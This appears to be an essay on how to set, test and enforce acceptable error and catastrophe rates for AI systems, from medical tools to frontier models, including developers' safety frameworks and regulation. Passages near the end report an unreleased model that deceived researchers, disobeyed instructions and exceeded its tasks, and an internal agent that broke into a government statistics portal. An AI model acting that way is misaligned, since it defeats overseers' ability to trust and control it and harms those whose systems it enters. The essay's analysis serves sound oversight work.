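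The police software's unequal false-alert rates weren't mathematically unavoidable. A false-alert rate covers only people who aren't on the watchlist, so it doesn't depend on how many members of a group are wanted. The Corsight test also used equal numbers of photos from each of the six groups. Black women had more false alerts at low thresholds because the software was worse at telling them apart from other people, and a better algorithm could fix that.

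### Setting the costs

The organisation that runs a system shouldn't set A and M by itself, because it rarely bears both. For a fraud detector, a minister or regulator could set the ratio after hearing from claimants as well as auditors, and then publish it. Few people can readily put a value on a false accusation, but they can discuss how many frauds they would let through to spare one honest family from being falsely accused.

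A patient can sometimes decide for herself how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss. One woman might accept 50 needless recalls to find one cancer earlier, so she would want a recall if her chance of cancer was at least 1 in 51, or about 2%. Another who would accept only 10 has a threshold of about 9%. If the chance is 5%, the clinic should recall the first woman and not the second. Letting the patient choose works only if she bears most of the harm from both kinds of error, understands the numbers, and doesn't take appointments from sicker patients. A patient with a contagious disease can't make the choice for everyone she might infect. A screening programme also needs a default for the many women who would rather not choose.

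Appeals can lower A only if people use them and the agency corrects its mistakes quickly. Suppose a wrongly stopped payment does a family 10 units of harm if it lasts for months and 1 unit if the agency restores it within a week. If 80% of wrongly accused families win a quick appeal, the average harm is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, and the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.74. If only 10% do, A is 9.1 and the threshold is still 0.90.

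An agency that sets its threshold on the assumption that appeals work should therefore count how many wrongly flagged people get their money back, and how soon. It can't rely on the share of appeals that succeed, because that leaves out everyone who never appealed. To find wrongly flagged people who didn't appeal, it has to recheck a random sample of the cases nobody appealed. The simplest way to reduce A is to keep paying claimants until an official has heard their side. The agency will lose some money to real fraud, but honest families can pay their rent in the meantime.

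## Testing whether the system meets the agreed rate

The hypothetical medical system is allowed at most one error in 2,000 consultations. Suppose its developer tests it on 2,000 consultations and doctors find no errors. This is only weak evidence that the system meets the limit, because a system exactly at the limit would make no errors in such a test 37% of the time.

### How many clean trials it takes

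If a system's error rate is e and its errors are independent, the chance of n consultations without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. To rule out that error rate with 95% confidence, the developer needs enough error-free consultations to bring this chance down to 5%. For small e, it reaches 5% when n × e is about 3. After n error-free consultations, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The medical system needs about 6,000 error-free consultations, and a limit of one in a million needs about 3 million.

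A good system can easily fail this test. If the medical system is wrong once in 4,000 consultations, half the permitted rate, it will get through 6,000 without an error only 22% of the time. A longer test that allows a few errors is fairer. With 34,000 consultations and up to 10 errors, the upper bound is still 1 in 2,000, and the same system passes about three times in four. But the developer can't repeat the short test until the system passes, and the regulator needs to know about every attempt. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, so after 14 attempts it has probably passed at least once.

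Testing the error rate for a small group takes a much larger sample when cases are drawn from ordinary use. If the limit is one in a million and the group accounts for 2% of cases, the tester needs 150 million error-free trials to include 3 million from that group. Testers can avoid this by recruiting from the group directly, if they can find enough cases. The medical system's 6,000 consultations would include only about 120 from such a group. If all 120 were error-free, the upper bound on the group's error rate would be 2.5%, which is 50 times that system's limit of 0.05%.

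The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that someone notices every error. If all 6,000 consultations come from 60 patients, a rare disease that the system doesn't recognise may never come up in the test. And if the doctors who mark the answers catch only half of the errors, a test in which they find none gives a bound of 6/n.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the same rule to American road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to show it was no deadlier. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's cars have now driven nearly 275 million miles, but the company has changed their software along the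 way, so the total is weaker evidence about the current version.

Testing a system against aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would need more than eight years to reach that total. Anyone who wants to verify such a rate before release needs a method that doesn't rely on waiting for failures.

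### A certificate for a braking system

Levy and Perl proposed a two-stage procedure for this in April 2026. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the operating conditions under which it applies. Then the developer runs a statistical test that an outside body can repeat. The test uses only the system's outputs, so it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

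They illustrate the method with an emergency-braking camera that has to recognise pedestrians. The test has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of images in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of each image, for example with added glare.
3. Record how much confidence the system gives to the likeliest wrong answer on each copy.
4. Check that these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), after a mathematical transformation if necessary, and use the curve to estimate how often the wrong answer would win.
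5. Average the estimates over all the images, and add a margin for sampling error.

The fourth step makes the test fast by estimating the chance of failure from how close the system comes to failing, much as an engineer might estimate the chance of a flood from ordinary river levels.

For the braking camera, Levy and Perl adopt aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours. They divide it among three conditions (sensor noise, glare and a scratched lens) according to how often each occurs. Suppose, with invented figures, that noise is always present, glare affects 5% of hours and scratches affect 1%. Failure rates of 0.4, 8 and 20 per billion hours in those conditions would exactly meet the limit, because 0.4 + 0.05 × 8 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.

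Levy and Perl don't report a sample size or a measured failure rate for the camera. They call the example a proof of concept and say that a full validation would need a real deployed system. The example illustrates the procedure, but it isn't evidence that any braking system meets the limit.

The bell curve is a big assumption at such low rates. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average. A few thousand scores can show that the curve fits near the middle, but they provide almost no evidence that it fits that far out. Levy and Perl cite a comparison on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, where the method came within 1% of the exact probabilities. With a language model and random typing errors, the scores often failed the check for normality, yet the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. That is very accurate for a limit of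 1 in 20, but 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times the braking limit.

Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee no longer holds when the scores fail the check. The developer can then count every possible case, which is feasible only for small problems, or narrow the operating conditions until the scores fit the bell curve. Narrowing is honest if the certificate lists the excluded conditions, but a car will still encounter the excluded kinds of glare. Levy and Perl would have a monitor in the car detect such conditions and trigger a safe fallback. The authority should still use road data to set the operating conditions before anyone knows which ones produce scores that fit the curve.

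The sampling margin also makes testing difficult, because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires ln(1/α) / (2t²) cases to keep the sampling error below t with confidence 1 − α. For a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence, that is about 2.3 billion billion images. Even testing the medical system against its limit would take about 6 million cases at 95% confidence, compared with 6,000 under the rule of three. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and could keep systems that are safe enough from being certified.

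The most serious gap is in the first step, where the sample contains only images the system gets right. A camera that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 on a clear day could therefore still receive a certificate. The authority would need a separate test for those misses.

The first stage is worth adopting even without the second. If an authority publishes the limit and the operating conditions, outsiders can repeat the test and prove a developer wrong. For a limit such as 1 in 2,000, the developer can simply count errors.

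### Why the rate in use can differ

Even a sound test measures the error rate of only one version of a system, used by people like those in the sample. Suppose the medical system is wrong in 0.04% of adults' consultations and 0.4% of children's. If children make up 2% of the test, the overall rate is about 0.047%, and the system passes. If parents then start using it at night and the children's share rises to 10%, the overall rate becomes 0.076%, well over the limit, even though the software hasn't changed.

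Strictly speaking, every software update resets the count of clean trials to zero, because a correction for one disease can spoil the answers about another. Rerunning old test cases takes little effort and catches some of this damage, but the developer has seen those cases and may have trained the new version on them, so each update also needs some new cases. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent audits of the leading AI companies and warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true.

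People also change their behaviour around a system. After a year of seeing mostly correct doses, the pharmacist who reviews the dose checker's output might catch only seven in ten dangerous errors instead of nine. Injuries would rise from 5 to 15 a year, but tests of the software alone would still give the same results.

Some errors also come to light more easily than others. If the medical system wrongly sends a patient to hospital, she will learn there that she is well. A patient it wrongly reassures goes home, and if he gets worse, his family may never connect this with the app. Complaints can even make the less harmed group look like the more harmed one. Suppose the system harms 20 people who speak fluent English and 100 who don't. If half of the first group and 5% of the second complain, the developer receives 10 complaints from the first and 5 from the second, and concludes that the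 first group has the bigger problem.

### What to count and when to stop

Complaints can reveal a new kind of harm, but a developer can't calculate an error rate from them. To estimate the rate, doctors need to check a random sample of ordinary consultations. Suppose they check 24,000 of the medical system's 5 million consultations each quarter. At five minutes each, this would occupy about four full-time doctors. A system exactly at the limit would average 12 errors in the sample.

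| Errors in the sample | What they show | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | The rate is within the limit, with 95% confidence | Continue |
| 7 to 19 | The sample can't settle it | Check more consultations, and add no new users |
| 20 or more | The rate is very probably above the limit | Restrict the system and find the cause |

A system exactly at the limit would reach 20 errors in only about 2% of quarters, while one with double the permitted rate would reach that number in about 82%. The middle row matters most because it determines who bears the burden of proof. Before release, the developer had to show that the system met the limit. If the regulator could act only on 20 errors or more, it would have to prove that the system breached the limit, and a system too poor to pass the original test could stay in use for years.

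The test needs separate counts for each kind of error and for each group in the record of who is harmed, with extra cases from small groups. Third parties also need a way to report harm. Someone who catches a disease from a wrongly reassured patient has no account with the developer, so the report form shouldn't require one.

A quarterly count is too slow for severe harm, because at double the permitted rate the system would cause two or three extra deaths in a quarter. One death shouldn't shut the system down automatically, since the limit allows about 10 a year, but each death should start an immediate search for other patients whom the same fault could affect. If the fault came with an update, the developer should restore the previous version before investigating.

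The developer can usually stop a system fastest, but it also loses the most money by stopping it, so it shouldn't be the only party that can. A hospital needs to be able to turn the system off for its own patients without permission or penalty, and the regulator needs to be able to restrict it everywhere. Outsiders probably shouldn't be able to stop it directly, because a rival company could abuse that power, but the regulator should have to reply to a credible report from them by a fixed date.

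Stopping a system also harms patients if the doctors who take over make more errors. The hospital should know in advance what it will use instead and how well that works. In many cases it would do better to withdraw the system only for the group of patients or the kind of question where it fails.

### Britain's plan for medical AI

Britain is deciding how to do some of this for medical devices. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent body that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up in September 2025, published its recommendations on 10 September. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). It concluded that regulators should monitor AI devices throughout their working life instead of relying on a single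 approval.

The commission wants new models to start with a provisional authorisation, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would use them under close supervision until the models had proved safe in practice. The public could look up a particular device's safety record, including any adverse incidents.

Under the proposals described in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, manufacturers would report on performance more regularly and have a process for reporting declines. The MHRA would improve its Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff report problems with medicines and devices, and could fine manufacturers that break the law. Contracts between manufacturers and hospitals would set out each side's risk controls, partly so that frontline staff aren't "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment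 responsibilities". That would help the pharmacist, provided her hospital also gives her enough time to check the doses.

HTN also reports the commission's finding that manufacturers place many of their own AI products in Class I, the lowest-risk category for medical devices, so regulators have a limited understanding of the risks to patients. Some of these products may need more oversight before use. A monitoring scheme that starts with approved devices would miss a product whose maker had declared it low-risk.

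The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), but some of its commitments are tentative. On provisional authorisation, for instance, it has committed only to "exploring" new pathways. The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers may change a device after approval, and a timetable for all 44 recommendations by spring 2027. It also opened a new round of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory methods on real products. This round focuses on how to monitor devices already in use.

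The MHRA's summary of the recommendations contains no maximum error rate and no number of incidents after which a product would be restricted. Each authorisation could include its own limit, since a single figure for all medical AI would make no sense. Without a limit, the MHRA may receive excellent data on a device whose performance is declining and then spend months arguing with the manufacturer about whether the decline matters. The commission's public research also gives the MHRA a good reason to require separate figures for each patient group. The 78 people who took part in its workshops wanted accuracy above all, and thought that AI shouldn't lead to worse care for any group.

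### Who takes the risk while the evidence comes in

Testing a system by counting harms puts people at risk, and a stricter limit doesn't reduce that risk. Showing that harm occurs at a rate of at most r takes 3/r trials without harm, and a system exactly at the limit would cause three harms on average in that many trials. Human drivers kill about three people over Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. During a trial of driverless cars, people in the test cities bear that risk.

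Releasing a system in stages reduces the harm if it turns out to be much worse than expected. The medical system could first run in the background while doctors answer the patients, so that its errors hurt nobody. Next, doctors could approve each answer before a patient sees it. Then 10,000 patients could use it directly. If its true error rate were ten times the limit, those patients would receive about 100 wrong answers in a year, with about a 1 in 10 chance that one of them would die. At the same error rate, releasing it to all 10 million users at once would cause about 100 deaths in a year.

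A background trial can't show how patients will behave once they rely on the answers, so the later stages are still necessary. A trial of 10,000 people will also almost certainly miss a fault that kills one user in a million, so monitoring has to continue after full release.

Patients in the third stage should know that they are taking part in a trial, stand to gain from it, and be able to see a doctor instead. Being fair to small groups is harder, because a year with 10,000 patients would produce about 400 consultations from a group that makes up 2% of users. That is enough to show only that the system's error rate for the group is below 0.75%, which is 15 times the limit. The developer could recruit more people from the group, who would then bear more of the trial's risk, or release the system to the whole group with little evidence. Recruiting more seems better, because people can refuse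 to take part and doctors will be watching their results closely.

HTN reports that provisional authorisation could begin with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. Starting there protects the first patients, but good results from a well-staffed teaching hospital may not carry over to a hospital where a single pharmacist checks 400 doses a day. So the trial should also include some ordinary hospitals before the MHRA grants full authorisation.

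Cyclists can't volunteer for a trial of driverless taxis or leave it, so the operator has to reduce the risk to them. It could limit the cars' speed, keep a safety driver on board at first, and stay away from the busiest cycle routes until it has results from quieter ones. The city should receive the crash reports directly and be able to suspend the trial.

A provisional authorisation also needs an end date, because a trial with satisfied users and a paying customer is easy to renew indefinitely. If the evidence is still inconclusive by then, the regulator could let the trial continue as long as the system appears to be at least as safe as the alternative. The developer shouldn't be able to add users until it has shown that the system meets the limit.

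## Setting limits when a frontier model could harm the whole public

A hospital can release a medical system to 10,000 patients first because a small trial limits the damage if the system is bad. A small trial doesn't limit the damage from a model that might help someone make a pandemic virus, because one user with bad intentions could start an outbreak that reaches people who have never heard of the model.

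A catastrophe caused by a frontier model could kill millions of people, and no company could pay for that much harm. The developer usually decides how much of this risk is acceptable, although almost no one at risk has a contract with it and most live in countries whose governments have no authority over it. There are no past disasters of this kind from which to estimate the risk. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 years of use without a catastrophe to show that a model causes fewer than one in 10,000 years, and developers replace their models within months.

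### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, it might allow a model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer has committed to add safeguards or stop, such as the ability to guide a biology undergraduate through making a known pathogen.

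Developers prefer capability thresholds because they can test what a model can do, while nobody can directly measure the chance of an attack. But the risk also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society can defend itself. Two models with the same test score can therefore pose very different risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that capability thresholds work poorly for some harms, because a capability test may reveal nothing about a risk to fundamental rights.

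Koessler and colleagues suggest using a risk threshold to choose the capability threshold. The developer starts with a limit on harm, maps the ways the model could lead to that harm, and estimates how capable the model would have to be to exceed the limit.

Suppose that 20 groups a year try to make a pathogen that could kill more than 1,000 people, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI (all figures are invented). If a regulator lets a model add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack, the model can raise each group's chance by at most 0.0001 ÷ 20 = 0.000005, or from 1 in 10,000 to 1.05 in 10,000. If safeguards stop 90% of the groups from getting any useful help, the model can raise each remaining group's chance by ten times as much, to 1.5 in 10,000. The developer then has to find out, perhaps from trials with harmless substitutes, which test score corresponds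 to an increase of that size.

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe the same relationship with three quantities: the risk tolerance, a measure of the danger (such as a test score) and a measure of the safeguards (such as the share of attempts they block). Choosing any two determines the third. They suggest surveying experts to connect test scores to harm. The experts might estimate which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal gang became 10 percentage points more likely to get malware into a large American company.

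The weak point is the estimate of how many groups will try. If 200 try instead of 20, the permissible help falls by a factor of ten. Intelligence agencies may have some idea of the true number, which developers probably lack, but they know less than developers about what the models can do. A regulator that could consult both would produce better estimates than either could alone.

Campos and colleagues want the tolerance expressed as a probability and a severity per year. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept a probability limit on a described event, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That figure is only an illustration, but it would be a very lenient limit. A 10% yearly chance means about a 65% chance of at least one such event over a decade. If five developers each reached a 10% limit, and the risks were independent,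 the chance of at least one event in a single year would be about 41%. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, so somebody has to divide it among the developers.

### What risk thresholds can and can't do

A common unit of harm lets a developer compare different dangers. Without one, the developer might spend heavily on preventing biological attacks while leaving a much larger risk from cyberattacks. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder to decide afterwards that a disappointing result is acceptable. A limit on harm lets developers find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule that prescribes particular safeguards may soon be out of date.

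A developer that can't change the limit still has a reason to lower its estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues propose using outside assessors and asking different people to estimate different steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen, growing it and releasing it. This makes it harder for anyone to skew the overall estimate, though the developer could still leave a route to harm out of the assessment.

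A general-purpose model has more effects than anyone could list, so the regulator has to say which ones count toward a risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold could include harm to users and harm by malicious users but exclude indirect effects, such as the harm to workers whom AI displaces. The regulator also has to choose the period over which harm is counted. A threshold for harm within 12 months would fit a company's yearly planning, but it could miss an attack by a terrorist who might need several years to develop a weapon.

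Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. For example, if an estimate exceeded the threshold, the developer might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests.

### Marginal risk and how small increases add up

Many developers assess a model's marginal risk rather than its total risk. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in some baseline situation. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library, its marginal risk is low, because withholding it prevents very little harm.

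How much risk a new model appears to add depends heavily on the baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. If the baseline moves with each release, total risk can keep rising while each increase looks small, which the paper calls a "boiling frog" dynamic.

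Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1 in 1,000, and each new model raises it by 10% from its level just before release (these figures are also invented). After 20 releases, the chance is about 6.7 times as high (1.1²⁰), or roughly 1 in 150. Every developer could truthfully report a 10% increase, even though the first model added 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance and the last added about 6 in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues therefore want developers to state marginal risk in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

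Absolute figures leave a problem unsolved when two companies offer equally dangerous models. Each company can say that withdrawing its own model would achieve nothing, because attackers would use the other one. Each model has a marginal risk of about zero, but the danger would disappear if the companies withdrew both. Koessler and colleagues also warn against including competitors' expected models in the baseline, since every company could then be reckless on the grounds that the others will be.

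A fixed baseline avoids much of this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses one for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, giving the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. A regulator could require every developer to use the same date and limit the total increase in risk since then. Developers could still use marginal risk to choose between two ways of releasing a model, but not to tell whether the public already faces too much risk.

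### What developers call acceptable

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' published policies on how well they define the risk the developer will tolerate. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%, and no company expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. The table compares four developers' policies, including the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta.

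| Developer | Example of a threshold | Description of acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams don't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe |
| OpenAI | "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could create new ones | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
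| Google DeepMind | The model could systematically change people's beliefs in high-stakes situations | No precise definition; thresholds mark a "heightened risk of severe harm" |
| Meta | The model could lead to a listed catastrophe, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud | A list of outcomes to "strive to prevent" |

None of these descriptions would let an outsider calculate whether a model is too dangerous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (ailabwatch) called OpenAI's standard of sufficiently minimising the risk "super vague", because that would be the right aim at any level of capability. Google DeepMind (2025) ties its manipulation threshold to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but doesn't say how much expected harm is too much.

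Developers can set precise thresholds. Anthropic does so for automated AI research, but its policy has no comparable figure for the chance of a catastrophe. The research threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now to limit catastrophic risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy also committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, separating what it will do alone from what it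 recommends for the whole industry. The company says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's reason is that a careful developer that paused alone would lose influence and the ability to do safety research, while the least careful developers set the pace. It adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet. The argument has some force, but every competitor can use it too. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported OpenAI's earlier statement that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system. If each company makes its promise conditional on what the others do, the least careful company determines how well the public is protected.

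Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models to the world justify the risks. It has also given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. This is better than an unexplained decision, but the company that earns revenue from the models still decides whether their benefits to the world outweigh the risks.

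### How OpenAI applied its own standard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025) requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for a model that reaches the Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, one way to reach it is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company couldn't rule out this level of ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. The company tightened security, monitored the model's reasoning for risky actions, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter rules.

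OpenAI was right to act before it had proof that the model was dangerous, because the harm could be so large. It released GPT-6 Astra in September. But the framework sets no maximum probability of harm that outsiders could use to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

Later that month OpenAI abandoned its planned October release of an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive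 researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a developer's own standard can stop a product, even one the company expected to be a major improvement. It is weaker evidence that the standard protects the public, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether the next one had to meet the same standard.

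Cancelling a release also doesn't remove the risk from using the model internally. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal was an internal system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that far less is known about how they decide to do so. Any limit on the risk to the public should therefore apply from the first internal use.

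### The European code and the White House accord

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to *Open Problems*, the code requires developers to set criteria for acceptable risk and to leave a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after testing, the tests miss some of its capabilities, or users get around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, halt deployment or recall the model. If the developer goes ahead, it must give its reasons in a report.

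The safety margin is the most useful part, and *Open Problems* finds that developers often leave it out. In the pathogen example, a developer that believed its safeguards stopped 90% of groups might have to assume they stopped only 80%. The share getting through would double from 10% to 20%, so the model could give each of those groups only half as much help. But the code lets developers express risk in words, such as "unlikely" and "high" impact, as well as in numbers, so two companies could both call a risk "unlikely" when one means 1 in 10 and the other means 1 in 10,000.

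In the United States, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the accord covers independent audits and protection against models that access systems unexpectedly, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

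The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
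| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Stan notes that the commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The controls are relevant to the Medicare breach because The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the aim of ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could check whether a company has such controls and whether they work. But none of these deadlines sets a maximum risk to the public, so an auditor could confirm that a company met its own standard even if that standard was too weak.

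### How nuclear limits compare

Nuclear regulators set limits themselves instead of leaving that to operators. American regulators use numerical safety goals to help decide which new requirements to impose on nuclear plants, much as Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds. The nuclear goals they describe cover individuals within 1 mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles. A frontier model has no such boundary, because an attacker can use it from anywhere and a virus can spread everywhere.

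A limit on each person's risk isn't enough. HSE's ceiling for the public would permit a model with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing everybody on Earth. That is an average of about 800,000 deaths a year, along with the same chance of losing every future generation.

Copying a societal risk limit from another industry wouldn't settle what the limit for frontier models should be, because existing limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people varied by a factor of 100,000, from 1 in a million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion for certain fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

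Like AI developers, nuclear engineers can't estimate the risk of a disaster by counting past ones, because there have been too few. Instead, they diagram how a series of faults could cause a meltdown and estimate the probability of each step, using long records of how often parts such as pumps and valves fail. AI developers can measure some steps, such as how often a safeguard blocks a dangerous request, but attackers look for the requests it misses. Unlike a valve's failure rate, a safeguard's can rise when someone publishes a way around it.

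### Whether a public body should set the number

The strongest reason for a public limit is that the public bears the risk. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to define risk thresholds, and Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process, as in aviation. At least within one country, a common limit would also address Anthropic's worry about acting alone, because a careful company would no longer lose ground to competitors that accepted more risk. Anthropic says the best approach is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. It also wants countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

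The main objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to apply it. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and assessors' estimates for a model range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. The model would pass if judged by a middle estimate of about 1 in 30,000, but fail if judged by the highest. A precise limit could then give a false impression of control, and a company could pass by hiring optimistic assessors.

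This uncertainty is a good reason not to let one estimate automatically determine whether a model is released, but developers can't avoid it by using capability thresholds alone. A company that decides a model is safe enough to release has implicitly judged that the chance of catastrophe is low enough. Leaving out the number only makes that judgement harder to challenge. A rough estimate can also be enough to reject a model. If every assessor put the chance of catastrophe above 1 in 100, they could conclude that the risk was too high without agreeing on the exact figure.

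When the estimates fall on both sides of the limit, the regulator still has to make a decision, and the formula for choosing between false alarms and misses can help. If releasing a dangerous model would be 10,000 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, delay is the better choice whenever the model has more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. That supports using a cautious estimate, as the European safety margin does.

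Critics could reply that a cautious estimate would block almost every advanced model, including ones that help develop vaccines or repair insecure software. These benefits should affect where the limit is set, although they are hard to measure. Shipping regulators, for instance, measured aviation's benefit by airline revenue, calculated the revenue per death, and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it can miss most of the value of a scientific discovery.

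A cautious limit can also stop short of a complete ban. The developer could give vetted researchers access first, which would reduce the number of potential attackers while the developer gathers better evidence. It would then have a commercial reason to narrow the range of estimates, whereas a rule that gives developers the benefit of the doubt rewards them for not investigating.

A regulator could reasonably start by setting a provisional limit on the total added risk from all frontier models, measured from a fixed date, and using it to choose capability thresholds. Each developer would publish its own risk estimate, including the full range and the assumptions behind it, and assessors chosen by the regulator would check it. A model whose range crossed the limit could stay in restricted use, and the developer would have to show that wider release was safe. The regulator should also hold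 public consultations on the limit before a model comes close to it, because a company with a finished product will press for a limit that allows its release.

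## How liability and insurance change the error rate a company chooses

A company that chooses its own error rate will pay for greater accuracy as long as the improvement costs less than the errors it would prevent. But the company has a financial reason to count only the harm it expects to pay for.

### A simple model

Suppose a company spends a/e per year to keep its error rate at e, where a is a constant. Let H be the harm the system would cause in a year if every decision were wrong, so an error rate of e causes H × e of harm. If the company pays a share s of that harm, its total yearly bill is a/e + s × H × e. The bill is lowest when an extra pound spent on accuracy saves one pound in damages, which happens at e = √(a/(s × H)).

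The table uses invented values of £100 for a and £100m for H.

| Share of harm the company pays | Error rate it chooses | Spending on accuracy | Harm done | Company's bill | Harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | £100,000 | £100,000 | £200,000 | £0 |
| A quarter | 0.2% | £50,000 | £200,000 | £100,000 | £150,000 |
| A hundredth | 1% | £10,000 | £1,000,000 | £20,000 | £990,000 |

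A company that pays for only 1% of the harm it causes saves £180,000 a year compared with one that pays for all of it, and its victims lose £990,000.

The size of the effect depends on how the cost of accuracy rises. In this model, each halving of the error rate costs twice as much as the one before, so a company that pays for a quarter of the harm chooses twice the error rate of a fully liable company. If every halving cost the same, the partly liable company would choose four times the fully liable company's rate.

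The model also leaves out customers who go elsewhere after a bad experience, regulators who can withdraw a product, and managers who don't want to hurt anybody. All three push the error rate down. The model assumes the company knows its own error rate, and it ignores safety research that would help every developer. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI points out that liability does little to encourage such research, because its benefits spread well beyond the company that pays for it.

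### Negligence and strict liability

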